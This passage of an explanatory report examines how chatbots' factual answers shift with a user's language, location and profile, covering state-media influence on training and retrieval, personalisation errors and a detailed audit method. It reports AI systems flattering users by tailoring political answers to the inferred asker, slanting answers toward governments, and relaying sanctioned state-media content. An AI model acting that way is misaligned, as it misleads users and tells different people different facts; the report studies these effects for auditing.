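The audit also tried to measure whether the news articles favoured one side. Articles among Google's top three results favoured Israel more often than those on the page as a whole, and the balance varied with the bots' location. But GPT-4o rated many articles as neutral that human raters considered pro-Israel, so these results depend on the rater. The proxy company had no suitable addresses in Palestine, Lebanon or Iran, so the audit included Saudi Arabia instead and can't show what Palestinians see.

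*Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024) comes closer to measuring factual accuracy. For ten days in early 2023, a pair of identical bots in each of three US and three South African cities searched YouTube using the same 48 English queries about COVID-19 topics. Across four ways of sorting the results, 31.55% of the top-ten videos supported misinformation. This rate is high partly because the queries included phrases such as "bill gates exposed", which most people would not type.

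The researchers scored each page of results from −1, if every video opposed misinformation, to 1, if every video supported it. With YouTube's default sorting, the average was −0.26 in the United States and −0.21 in South Africa. The two countries' scores did not overlap, so the paper reports a large effect. But a gap of 0.05 is small on a two-point scale, and the results in both countries leaned against misinformation. When the researchers sorted by rating instead, the American results were slightly worse.

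Before the main audit, Jung and colleagues checked which location signal YouTube used. They ran bots on servers in California, France and South Africa, and set every browser to report the same coordinates in Paris. The results still differed by server location. Compared with the overlap between identical bots, the overlap with France was 0.15 lower for California and 0.11 lower for South Africa. The researchers concluded that YouTube followed the network address and ignored the false device location. The test shows that the address mattered, but to show that the coordinates had no effect, they would have needed to keep the address fixed and change only the coordinates. Chen and Koudas found a similar pattern in Gemini, so an auditor who changes only a browser's reported position could wrongly conclude that a product ignores location.

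### News in six languages, asked from one country

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, tested six chatbots with web search on. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the team turned articles from six BBC services into multiple-choice questions in the language of the article, 2,100 in total.

Average accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The difference partly reflects the questions, because the Hindi ones came from different articles, which more often covered local events, transport and education. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared questions on the same topic.

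All the questions in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) came from servers in the United States, so its results for six regions do not compare users in those regions. The university's AI institute acknowledges that using US servers may have led the chatbots to rely more on English sources. Someone in Delhi might have received better answers. The paper also calls the chatbots production systems but lists API identifiers for them, so the consumer apps could have performed differently too.

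When the chatbots got a Hindi question wrong, they had often used an English page on the same subject. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an English industry website that put the figure at 10–12%. The test counted this as an error because it didn't match the BBC article, although the two sources may have counted different things. A Hindi speaker would get no clear sign that the figure came from an English source. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other website, including Hindi news outlets.

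Suzgun and colleagues also tried to find the causes of the errors, which most audits can't do, by having three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers. The chatbot had not found enough relevant material in 38.8% of cases, and had found a related source with different details in 32.7%. Turning off web search reduced accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%, which confirms that the chatbots depended on search for recent news.

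An audit can establish what a user received, but tracing an error to one component usually requires the company's own records of the search and the hidden instructions. A Hindi article might be missing from the search index, or the search engine might rank it too low. The model might have written its search query in English, or the BBC might have blocked the company's crawler. Someone outside the company sees only the question, the answer and the cited pages, and any of these faults could produce the same wrong answer.

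## Evidence on causes in training text, search results and tuning

Researchers who can't see a company's records can still test possible causes one at a time. They can add text to an open model's training data, choose the pages a model reads before it answers, or give it information about the user, then see how its answers change. These experiments show what can shift an answer, but it is harder to show that the same cause shifted a particular answer from ChatGPT or Gemini, because companies publish little about how they build their products.

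### From government scripts to chatbots' answers

Chupilkin suspected that models' training text contained wartime propaganda but did not trace any. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies that follow Chinese state media from the web into training data and look for its effects in models' answers.

The first study searched CulturaX, an open collection of web pages like those developers use to train models, for wording from about 730,000 news articles. Most were newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long stretches of text with at least one article. Among documents that mentioned political leaders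 or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matches.

Waight and colleagues note that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it counts copies of the state articles anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia text in the same way, the state articles still produced 12 times as many matches.

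Commercial developers don't reveal their training text, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models' output. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each. Depending on the model, between 3% and almost 10% of the completions nearly matched the original. The rate was at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, so the models had most likely seen them repeatedly in training rather than guessed the endings of unfamiliar clichés.

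Only the third study tested the causal effect of training text, by changing what a model learned. It used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its original training. The researchers trained separate versions further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. They then gave each version the same instruction tuning in English. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model that had received only the instruction tuning.

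After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese prompts nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 extra web pages both answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese. Among other languages, it was strongest in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, but it also appeared in English.

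The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The experiment probably also exaggerates state media's influence on a commercial model, because the scripted articles were among the last texts the model was trained on, and models tend to be more affected by text from late in training. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but acknowledge that they don't know how closely their setup resembles commercial training.

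The fourth study tested commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce. When language models did the judging, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% with Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% with Claude 3 Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with 952 questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party, which real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

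Because each comparison changed only the language, these two audits show that asking in Chinese leads to more favourable answers about China. They don't show that state media are the reason, since Chinese writers who aren't following an official line may also write more warmly about China than writers in English do. However, several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This points towards official coverage, because national pride would not explain the answers about North Korea.

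The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. The less free a country's press, the more often answers in that language were more favourable to its government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the local language were slightly harsher.

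This last result is a correlation. Countries that control their press also differ from others in wealth, in how much they publish online and perhaps in how openly people criticise leaders. Waight and colleagues also asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The trend did not appear, which rules out the explanation that these languages simply produce kinder answers about every government. The original trend held when they used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and mostly held with Chinese.

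Together, the studies make a good case that controlled media affect the tone of answers about governments. The case is weaker for fixed facts because the studies measured favourability, not accuracy. Whether China is an autocracy is partly a matter of definition, unlike whether a court annulled an election. A small supplementary study of 41 vaccine schedules used in more than 59 countries comes closer to facts. Its results suggest that public health agencies can also influence answers in their own languages. This influence may be welcome, since a parent in Hungary who asks in Hungarian probably wants the Hungarian schedule.

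### The same tests on newer models

In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that the paper spent almost a year and a half in review and that its models were essentially retired by publication. They therefore repeated the tests on 2026 models. The *Model Audit* page of their results website covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The relationship with press freedom also persisted.

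The rerun drops any question that the model refused in either language. In the original audits, the judge assessed refusals like any other answer, and they usually lost. If a model declined to discuss Xi in Chinese but answered in English, the judge would probably choose the English answer as more favourable, which would hide any tendency to praise Xi in Chinese.

Excluding refusals gives a cleaner measure of tone, but it ignores that a model may refuse in one language and answer in another, which matters to users. It also removes a lot of data for some models. According to the *Cross-National Audit* page, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions about the 37 countries, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If models refuse the most sensitive questions most often, the remaining questions are milder than the full set.

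The rerun also replaced the single judge with a panel of up to six models, so part of any change in the size of the language gap between the old and new models could come from the method. Changes in method could also affect the results for memorised phrases. The *Memorization Evidence* page reports higher rates for newer and larger models, but the newer ones could write four times as much text per phrase and were told to continue the text without comment. The researchers applied a looser matching rule to both older and newer models, counting the phrase wherever it appeared in the reply, but longer replies have more places where a match could occur.

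### How much state media is on the web

China is an unusual case because it has a huge amount of other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) looked at state media much more broadly. The researchers took two large web collections that developers use for training and extracted every page from known state outlets' websites. The resulting dataset, released in October 2026, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. "State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls.

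The table shows what share of all web pages in several languages came from state media, and how much of that share came from government-controlled outlets.

| Language | State media's share of pages | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
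| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

For Chinese, the share was 0.2%, well below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The figures are compatible because Li and colleagues counted only the outlets' own websites, and most of the copies that Waight and colleagues found were elsewhere. The shares in the table therefore probably underestimate how much state-written text a model is trained on.

State media never made up more than 0.6% of English pages, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages, which controlled outlets mostly did not do. Part of the overall increase comes from applying 2025 ratings to every year, which counts broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled from the start. With 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

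### What the model reads before it answers

Retrieved pages are easier to test than training text because a researcher can swap the pages without changing the model. Li and colleagues, who include the creators of BorderLines, used that dataset's questions on disputed territories. They gave four models articles to use in answering, which a search had picked from a chosen set of state outlets. In one version, the search covered only outlets from the country whose language the question used, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. In the other, it covered outlets from all the claimant countries.

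Giving models one country's state media pushed their answers towards that country's claims. The largest shifts came from articles in English, which governments aim at foreign readers. With these articles, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R named the controlling country more than twice as often in that country's language as in the other claimants' languages. Li and colleagues think the English articles had more effect probably because they are more polarising and because English text biases models more easily. They did not measure how much each factor contributes.

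Every model was more consistent across languages when given articles from all the claimants. An earlier experiment with Wikipedia by Li and others, published in 2025, similarly found that retrieving articles in several languages gave the most consistent answers, while using a single language increased the bias. An assistant that searches in several languages should therefore contradict itself less on disputed territories.

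More consistent answers were not more accurate by the study's measure, which was agreement with Wikipedia. Pooled articles produced the lowest agreement. Across both versions, state media reduced agreement in eight of 16 comparisons and increased it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia increased agreement in seven of eight comparisons, as expected when Wikipedia is also the answer key. On questions of contested status, an answer that moves away from Wikipedia's choice of a single country is not always wrong.

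Pooling also doesn't guarantee balance. For a separate comparison of coverage, the researchers had 215,984 English articles from Russian state outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements the researchers extracted. A search for the closest matches in such a pool would mostly return articles saying that Crimea "rejoined" Russia. The articles in Russian and Ukrainian were much more balanced, so including local languages can matter as much as including both countries.

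This experiment is strong evidence that retrieved pages can change an answer, but it tested four models from 2024 and made them read only state media. A real search usually returns a mixture of sources. Audits give a better idea of how often state outlets reach users. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found Russian state-attributed sources in nearly 18% of 300 chatbot responses, though the audit included biased questions, which could have raised that figure. Its analysts set their VPNs to countries where people speak the language of the question, so location and language changed together. Policy Genome's search results included Russian state or state-linked media for some questions in Russian but for none of the matching English ones, which suggests that language alone can make a difference.

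Users can also ask for such sources directly. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. Three produced full summaries with links and quotations, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). They sometimes did so after opening pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions. The Insider identifies the three as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and dates the tests to June and August.

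RSF's test shows that blocking a website doesn't necessarily stop a chatbot from passing on its content. The test doesn't show that the three chatbots use RT to answer ordinary questions about the war. People who ask for RT's headlines expect RT's version of events, but someone who asks how many people died in an attack may never notice that the number came from RT.

### How information about the user can change a fact

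Even with the same training and the same pages, a model may answer differently because it has information about the user. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, studied this with records of users' earlier conversations. They count an error as caused by personalisation only if the model gets the question right without the user's history. For a question x and a user history u:

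Error(x, u) = 1 if the model's answer to x is right without u and wrong with u; otherwise 0

The definition would work just as well if u were a country. A model would score 1 if it correctly answered that a court annulled Romania's election but denied it when the profile listed "Moscow".

Sun and colleagues think these errors arise because a model doesn't keep information about the user separate from facts about the world. The model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Adding the user's history changes those numbers and can disturb the ones that lead to the right answer. The researchers report that the numbers changed more when the history led to a wrong answer than when the answer stayed right. This is weak evidence, because they took the numbers from the responses themselves, and two responses that give different answers would differ more anyway.

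The PFQABench test set contains 1,000 questions for 500 simulated users. Half require the user's history to answer, and half are factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. The researchers tried four common ways of supplying the history to three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%.

Those scores are poor, but the main comparison doesn't include the same models without any history, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from personalisation. Two other results are more informative. When the researchers retrieved relevant parts of the history, factual accuracy fell as they made more of it available. In a simulation where large models taught facts to small ones, the small models learned about 10 percentage points less from teachers that had a user history. No people took part, so the effect on human learners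 is unknown.

The proposed repair, called FPPS, works inside the model while it answers. It first finds the layer of the model where the history most affects the probability of the correct answer. A simple classifier then estimates the probability p that the history is interfering with a fact. If p reaches a threshold τ, FPPS removes the history's effect. Otherwise it makes a small adjustment:

If p ≥ τ: new state = h′ − v

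If p < τ: new state = h′ + γ(p − 0.5)s

Here h′ is the model's internal state with the history, v is the change the history caused, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. The direction s points from typical personal answers towards typical factual ones. When p is below 0.5, the adjustment reverses and makes the model rely more on the history.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it received relevant parts of the user's history.

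| Version | Personal questions correct | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.6% | 8.8% |
| Removal only | 25.6% | 80.8% |
| Adjustment only | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Both | 34.8% | 80.4% |

Removing the history's effect produced nearly all of the improvement on factual questions, and the adjustment helped preserve the personal answers. Across all models and methods, the combined version raised factual accuracy to between 58.0% and 85.2% and never lowered scores on personal questions by more than four points.

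The repair requires access to the model's internal numbers, so only the developer could add it to a product like ChatGPT. The classifier's task may also have been easy, because trivia questions look quite different from questions about the user's own past. "How old do I have to be to vote?" and "Did the court annul the vote?" are closer in subject, but only the first has an answer that depends on the user's country. Even Romanou and colleagues' experts found questions of this kind hard to sort.

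Sun and colleagues found that irrelevant user information can make factual answers worse, at least in small models, but they didn't vary the user's country on its own, so their results don't show that location has this effect. An operator could first try a simpler remedy, which is to leave the location out of the prompt unless the question needs it.

### Inherited and deliberate differences

A difference is inherited if it comes from the training text or search results and nobody at the company chose it, and deliberate if the company created it with a rule, filter, hidden instruction or tuning aimed at that result. If a government publishes articles to influence chatbots, the effect is deliberate on the government's part but inherited by the company.

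Waight and colleagues interpret their findings as influence that chatbots inherited from government-controlled media. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* that the findings are not evidence that AI companies set out to please governments, or that governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind. The researchers do expect governments to try to influence chatbots this way in future.

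The effects of tuning are harder to judge from outside the company. In the Llama experiment, ordinary instruction tuning in English did not erase the effect of the scripted news, so a company can pass on a slant from the training text without adding one of its own. Weeber and colleagues showed with their left-wing and right-wing models that tuning can also create a slant in several languages at once.

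Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a bias that is present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already very favourable, describing China's legal system as fundamentally fair, for example. The *Cross-Model Audit* page therefore also compares different models' answers in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages, with odds of giving the more favourable answer about 40 times those of the average model.

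A slant that appears in every language suggests that the developer chose it, but doesn't prove it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, which gives DeepSeek a reason to tune its models this way. The company may also have used more Chinese text in training. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains that a developer's home region affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules, and that outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

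To find out why answers differ, an auditor could keep the language fixed and change only the network address. Differences inherited from training text should mostly depend on the language, so an answer that changes with the address would suggest that the search results or a rule caused the change. Repeating the test with search off would help separate those two causes. With an open model, researchers can check whether a difference exists before tuning, or compare a company's service with the same model run on their own computers. A difference that appears only in the service suggests a filter or hidden instruction, as in the comparison of DeepSeek's service with its downloadable model.

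Timing can also help identify the cause of a slant, because one that comes from training text should not appear overnight in a model that hasn't been retrained. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up South Africa's racial politics, and its developer, xAI, acknowledged that a change to the chatbot's software was the cause. xAI called the change unauthorised, so even a deliberate difference may not reflect company policy.

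The most direct evidence would come from the company's records, including its system prompts, its instructions to the people who rate answers, and its rules for choosing training text and search results. An instruction to describe a war differently for users in one country would settle the question. Without one, the records might still show whether staff knew about a difference and chose to leave it in place.

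## How to audit an assistant by varying location signals

The experiments described so far each changed only one or two location signals, and they used different questions, models and scoring methods. This makes it hard to say whether a user's language matters more than their network address, or what happens when the two conflict. An audit could find out by changing every signal on the same set of questions, without help from the assistant's developer. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, just by sending it prompts, and found that it gave worse answers to prompts in English dialects with lower social standing.

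### Choosing the questions

The audit needs all four kinds of question. If it tested only fixed facts, an assistant that ignored location completely would get a perfect score, even though it would fail everyone who asked about their local voting age. Greece and Turkey are a good pair of countries to test because they disagree about several islands and about Cyprus.

| Kind | Example | Good result |
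|---|---|---|
| Place-dependent | How old do I have to be to vote? | 17 for a user in Greece, 18 for a user in Turkey |
| Fixed-fact | Which countries recognise Northern Cyprus as a state? | Only Turkey, for every user |
| Contested-status | Which country owns the islets of Imia, or Kardak? | Both governments' claims, for every user |
| Naming | What are the two disputed islets east of Kalymnos called? | Depends on the naming rule the auditor accepts |

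Auditors can also use place-dependent questions to check whether a signal reached the assistant at all. If the assistant gives the same voting age after the auditor switches to a Turkish network address, it may not be using the address. Consistent answers about Cyprus would then be weak evidence of how it treats users it believes are in Turkey.

These questions need a separate answer key for each country. Mor-Lan and colleagues built keys for three German-speaking countries and seven French-speaking ones, so an auditor can change the country without changing the language. A key must also allow for differences within a country, such as Canada's drinking age, which is 18 or 19 depending on the province.

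The fixed-fact questions should include a control group unrelated to either country, such as how many moons Mars has. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put 573 election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They similarly added 32 questions from tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They also separated questions whose answers the campaign might change from those whose answers it shouldn't, such as how the election process works. An audit that runs for more than a few days needs the same separation, or the effect of a news event could be mistaken for an effect of location.

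### Changing the signals

The auditor starts with an English question and no location, then changes one signal at a time: the language of the question, a remark such as "I live in Turkey", the country in the system prompt, and the network address. The auditor then tests the signals in combination. Four signals with two values each, Greek and Turkish, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Some pair a question in Turkish with an address in Athens, the kind of mix that migrants and travellers often produce.

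An auditor can't predict how location signals will act in combination by testing each one alone. Col and Chan found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the user's country less often when both the profile and the system prompt named it than when only the profile did.

The choice of countries also affects the results. In the same study, all five models leaked the location most for countries in Oceania and relatively little for those in Asia. Part of that gap may come from the word search, which would count any mention of "islands" as a leak for the Solomon Islands. Still, an audit that compared only Australia with Japan might not represent the rest of the world well.

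An auditor can set the language, the remark and the system prompt through a developer interface, but should also test the network address in the consumer app, which may use it differently. Cen and colleagues wanted to include chatbot apps but gave up because the apps limited the number of questions, and removing the influence of earlier chats would have required opening new accounts every day. Testing apps has since become easier, as the 2026 test of three apps by Wang, Baumann and colleagues showed.

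With 400 fixed-fact questions and ten runs of each, the 16 combinations require 64,000 requests per assistant. That is affordable through a developer interface. Cen and colleagues sent OpenAI's models about 2.5 million requests for roughly $17,000, including free credits, which is less than a cent each. They saved money by cutting off answers after 128 tokens (about 100 words), but many answers from the models with web search then ended before reaching the main point, which made them look more alike than they were. An auditor would do better to ask fewer questions and keep the whole answer.

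### Controls

Changing the country in a prompt also changes its wording, and some answers will differ for that reason alone. Five controls help separate the possible causes of a difference.

| Control | What the auditor sends | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No location | The question alone | The assistant's default answer |
| Placeholder | "Location: Unknown" | The effect of having a location line |
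| Harmless rewording | The same question in slightly different words | Sensitivity to wording |
| Uninvolved country | "Location: Uruguay" | The effect of naming any country |
| Identical repeat | Exactly the same prompt again | Repeat-run disagreement |

The placeholder is worth including because some responses in Col and Chan's study treated "Unknown" as a country. The uninvolved country tests whether an assistant favours Turkey for Turkish users or answers differently whenever a prompt names a country. The Poli-Bias study of imaginary wars lacked this control.

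Harvey and colleagues show that paired prompts can easily differ in unintended ways. Earlier researchers had tested models for dialect bias with tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets that paid workers had rewritten in standard English. The workers were supposed to keep the swear words, but in more than 10% of pairs the original contained more of them than the rewrite. A model that responded badly to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. In a location audit, "I'm a student in Athens" and "I live in Turkey" have the same flaw, because only one mentions studying. The two sentences should be identical except for the country.

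Repeating each test matters most, because assistants normally choose their words partly at random, and switching that off doesn't make a commercial model fully repeatable. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* cites several studies in which hosted models varied at settings that should have produced the same text every time. *Dating the Model* (2026) explains that the output also depends on details outsiders can't control, such as the type of processor and how many requests the company handles together. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) tested 26 small and medium-sized models on multiple-choice questions, and the small ones answered consistently only about 50% to 80% of the time.

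### Dates and updates

The date can also change an answer. Many open models receive today's date in hidden text before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date for six open models on four standard tests. When they switched between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%. With the date fixed, the models reproduced their answers exactly.

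The models' average scores moved by only about two percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. Location could have the same kind of effect, so an auditor should compare answers question by question. An assistant could be equally accurate for users in two countries but get different questions wrong in each.

So the auditor should test all the locations at the same time, with the repeats and other controls mixed in. Even then, time zones can affect the results if an app passes on the user's local date. In December, Los Angeles and Sydney share a calendar date for only five hours a day. An auditor who writes the system prompt can use the same date for every location.

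Testing one country after another is riskier still, because models can change without notice. Cen and colleagues saw a lasting shift in the answers of several Claude and GPT models on 3 September 2024, which they could not explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted even though they had requested a fixed version. They switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so a change in their own software may have caused the shift. An auditor who had tested Greece in August and Turkey in September could have mistaken it for an effect of location.

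### Scoring the answers

Cen and colleagues compared answers by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring the distance between the lists. This is fast, but it can't reliably distinguish a change of style from a change of fact. For example, "The court annulled the vote" and "The court did not annul the vote" contradict each other but share a subject and nearly all their words.

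A better method is to break each answer into claims that someone can check. A complete answer to "What happened in Cyprus in July 1974?" would include at least two. Officers backed by the Greek junta overthrew President Makarios on 15 July, and Turkish troops landed on 20 July. The auditor can then record four kinds of difference separately:

- Contradiction: one answer says that Turkish troops landed and the other denies it.
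- Omission: one answer leaves out the coup.
- Refusal: the assistant declines to discuss the subject for one of the users.
- Changed emphasis: both answers contain both events, but one spends a sentence on the coup and a paragraph on the landing.

Adding these up in a single score would hide what matters most to users, since a contradiction about a fact is usually worse than a change of emphasis. In one example of changed emphasis, Cen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the debate over healthcare in the United States before 2024. When the prompt began "I am a Democrat", the answer mentioned the expansion of Medicaid and proposals for Medicare for All. When it began "I am a Republican", the answer listed health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. The two answers don't contradict each other, but Democrats and Republicans would learn about different policies.

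Most audits will need a language model to score the answers, because there are too many for people to read. This judge model should not know where the user was, so the auditor has to remove phrases such as "since you're in Turkey" and present each pair of answers in random order. Answers in different languages also reveal the location, so the auditor has to translate them first and check that the translation hasn't changed any claims. The judge's prompt needs a fixed date too, because Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date altered judges' verdicts.

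People should then check a random sample of the judge's work. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, build on a method that uses such a sample to correct the judge's overall figure:

Corrected rate = P + (J_all − J_sample)

The corrected rate is P + (J_all − J_sample), where P is the share of sampled pairs that people consider different, J_sample is the judge's share for the same pairs, and J_all is the judge's share for all pairs. In an invented example, people find a difference in 19% of the sample, while the judge finds one in 21% of the sample and 20% of all pairs. The corrected rate is then 19 + (20 − 21) = 18%.

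Emmenegger and colleagues paid 5,760 people to compare pairs of answers, and five people rated almost every pair. The raters judged how similar the answers were in "deep meaning", which included facts, tone and framing but excluded formatting and style. That wording kept them from marking trivial differences, but it combined facts and tone in one score. Auditors checking factual answers should ask about facts and tone separately.

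### A worked example

Suppose an auditor compares an assistant's answers to users in Greece and Turkey on 200 politically sensitive fixed-fact questions and 200 control questions, running each question ten times per location. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Questions | Pairs that differ between locations | Pairs that differ between identical runs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 18% | 11% | 7 points |
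| Control | 9% | 7% | 2 points |

The figure for identical runs is the average for the two locations, because an assistant may be less consistent in one of them. An auditor who reported only the 18% would blame location for disagreement that mostly occurs even when the location stays the same. The 2-point excess on the control questions suggests that changing the country slightly affects even answers about Mars. Subtracting it leaves 7 − 2 = 5 points as the extra effect of location on sensitive questions.

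Five points doesn't mean that 5% of users get a different answer because of where they are. Take a question with two possible answers, yes and no. If the chance of a yes is p in Greece and q in Turkey, then:

Excess = [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The excess is the square of the difference in probability, so it makes moderate shifts look small. If an assistant denied a true fact in 10% of its answers in Greece and 30% in Turkey, the excess would be only 4 points, even though denials were three times as common in Turkey. The excess also doesn't show which country got the worse answers. The auditor should therefore also report the rate of each kind of error in each country.

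The 5-point estimate needs an interval, because a different set of questions would have given a different result. The auditor can draw 200 sensitive questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and do the same for the control questions. Whenever a question comes up, all its runs come with it. The auditor recalculates the effect, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the excess had a standard deviation of 20 points across the sensitive questions and 12 across the control ones, the interval would be about:

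5 ± 1.96 × √(20²/200 + 12²/200) = 5 ± 3.2

The effect is then probably between 1.8 and 8.2 points. Uncertainty from the human check of the judge would widen this range somewhat.

Running a question many times doesn't make up for having few questions. If an answer about Cyprus changes with location in all ten runs, the auditor can be fairly sure about that question but has learned nothing about the others. The uncertainty of the average excess is roughly:

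Standard error = √[(b² + r²/m) ÷ n]

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of runs of each, b is how much the true excess varies between questions, and r is the random variation from a single run. More runs shrink only the part of the error that comes from r. With b = 15 points and r = 42 points, the same 2,000 runs per location give very different precision for the sensitive questions:

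| Questions | Runs of each | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | ± 6.8 points |
| 200 | 10 | ± 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | ± 2.1 points |

An auditor who had 20 questions but treated all 2,000 runs as separate questions would report a margin of error of about 2 points. The 7-point excess would then look reliable, even though the real range would be from almost zero to about 14 points.

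### The user that a prompt implies

A model can make assumptions about who is asking even when a prompt gives no location, so such a prompt may not be a neutral baseline. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this in April 2026 with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the models the 500 survey questions on which US Democrats and Republicans differ most, first with no introduction and then with the opening "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" or its conservative Republican equivalent. For the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear.

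| Stated identity | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Models thought the person wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the person behind a question with no stated identity, 94% of the 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. Most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. Stating that the question came from a university researcher changed the results by at most five points in any model.

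The large shift for Republicans is convincing because three further runs of the main questions gave nearly the same result, and all six models moved in the same direction. It is less clear that trying to please an imagined academic is what makes the models lean left when users don't introduce themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the Republican opening moved answers about eight times as far as the Democratic one. But models that already agree with Democrats on most questions have little room to move further left, which could explain much of the difference. A model's account of what someone wants to hear may also have little to do with how it chose its answer. And models could interpret "I want your view" from a self-described conservative as a request for a conservative view.

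The study covers American opinions, so it doesn't show that factual answers would shift in the same way. It does give auditors a reason to use real users' wording instead of multiple-choice questions. An assistant will probably assume that a user with no stated location is American, so the auditor should treat "no location" as one more condition and compare Greece directly with Turkey and Uruguay.

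Törnberg and Schimmel wanted to draw a conclusion about models, so their main test counted each of the six models, rather than each of the thousands of answers, as one observation. If each model were equally likely to shift in either direction, all six would shift the same way 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. Lowering that figure requires testing more models, not just asking more questions.

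### Network addresses that are somewhere else

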